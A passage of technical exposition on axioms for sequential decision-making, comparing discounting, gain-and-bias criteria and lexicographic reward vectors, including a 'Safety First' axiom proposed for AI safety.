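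They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories of observations and actions. Four of their axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing each of two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Continuity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

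The fifth axiom fixes how much a difference between two histories shrinks when the same step precedes both. If it never shrinks, there is no discounting, and an agent who faces two histories with equal probability does not mind which of them a given step delays. A preference satisfies all five axioms exactly when it amounts to maximizing the expected total of a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that may also vary from step to step.

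Bowling and colleagues compare policies that run indefinitely by their expected totals at all horizons from some point on. Without discounting, this is the catching-up criterion, so it ranks neither action above the other in the three-state example when c is between 0 and 2. They describe the comparison as just one simple way to handle infinite sequences. They also prove that a policy with a higher gain eventually has a higher total, as does a policy with an equal gain and a higher bias. These results assume that the gain and the bias exist as ordinary limits, but the bias has no ordinary limit in the three-state example.

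The two-state process shows that a scalar reward at each step does not guarantee a scalar score for each policy. The total reward is a single number at every finite horizon, and continuity fails only when the horizon is infinite. Let A be the stream (1, 1, 1, …), B the stream (1, 0, 0, …) and C the stream (0, 0, 0, …). After n periods, a mixture that gives A with probability p and C otherwise has an expected total of np, while B has a total of 1, so the two are equally good if p = 1/n. This break-even probability shrinks to 0 as n grows. With an infinite horizon, the mixture is better than B for every p above 0 and worse at p = 0, so no probability makes them equally good.

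Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study agents whose preferences violate continuity even over finite histories. They build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem that a preference satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by a list of expected utilities. The lists are compared lexicographically, so a later entry matters only when all earlier entries tie.

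Hausner's theorem does not fix how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are necessary and sufficient. Their *Safety First* axiom concerns an outcome so bad that any positive probability of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This outcome has utility (−1, 0), and a safe outcome with ordinary utility x has utility (0, x). A policy that has a 0.1 per cent risk of disaster and otherwise earns a million scores (−0.001, 999,000). It ranks below a safe policy that earns 1, which scores (0, 1). They suggest using such rewards in AI safety, for instance to prioritise keeping a system inside a sandbox.

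Safety takes strict priority over reward here, as gain does over bias in the two-state process, but for a different reason. An agent accepts Safety First because of what it thinks about the disaster, and the axiom applies even to a single decision. Gain takes priority because the same small advantage adds up over infinitely many periods, so no one has to regard a higher gain as infinitely important.

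Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that a finite process with lexicographic rewards has a deterministic stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. An agent that maximizes one total subject to a limit on another may instead have to randomize, and its best stationary policy may depend on where it starts. The lexicographic theorem assumes, however, that each entry in the reward list has its own discount factor below 1. In the Safety First model, the discount factor for the probability of safety is 1 until the process ends, so the theorem as stated does not cover the model that motivates the paper. For gain and bias, Blackwell's theorem already provides an optimal stationary policy without discounting.

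They acknowledge that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the agent should not trade one objective for the other. This is also a serious reservation about gain and bias. Raising the gain g from 0.5 to 0.5001 justifies giving up a reward of 1 in the first period, although the agent needs 10,000 periods to recover it.

If the process ends with the same probability after each period, the priority disappears. With a probability of 1 per cent, the agent can expect 99 periods after the first, so (b, g, g, …) is worth a single number, b + 99g. This is equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99. *Evaluating the Infinite* replies that even if the probability of ending is constant, uncertainty about how low it is can make the expected duration infinite again. If the agent considers all values between 0 and 1 equally likely, the expected number of periods is infinite, and so is the weight on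 g.
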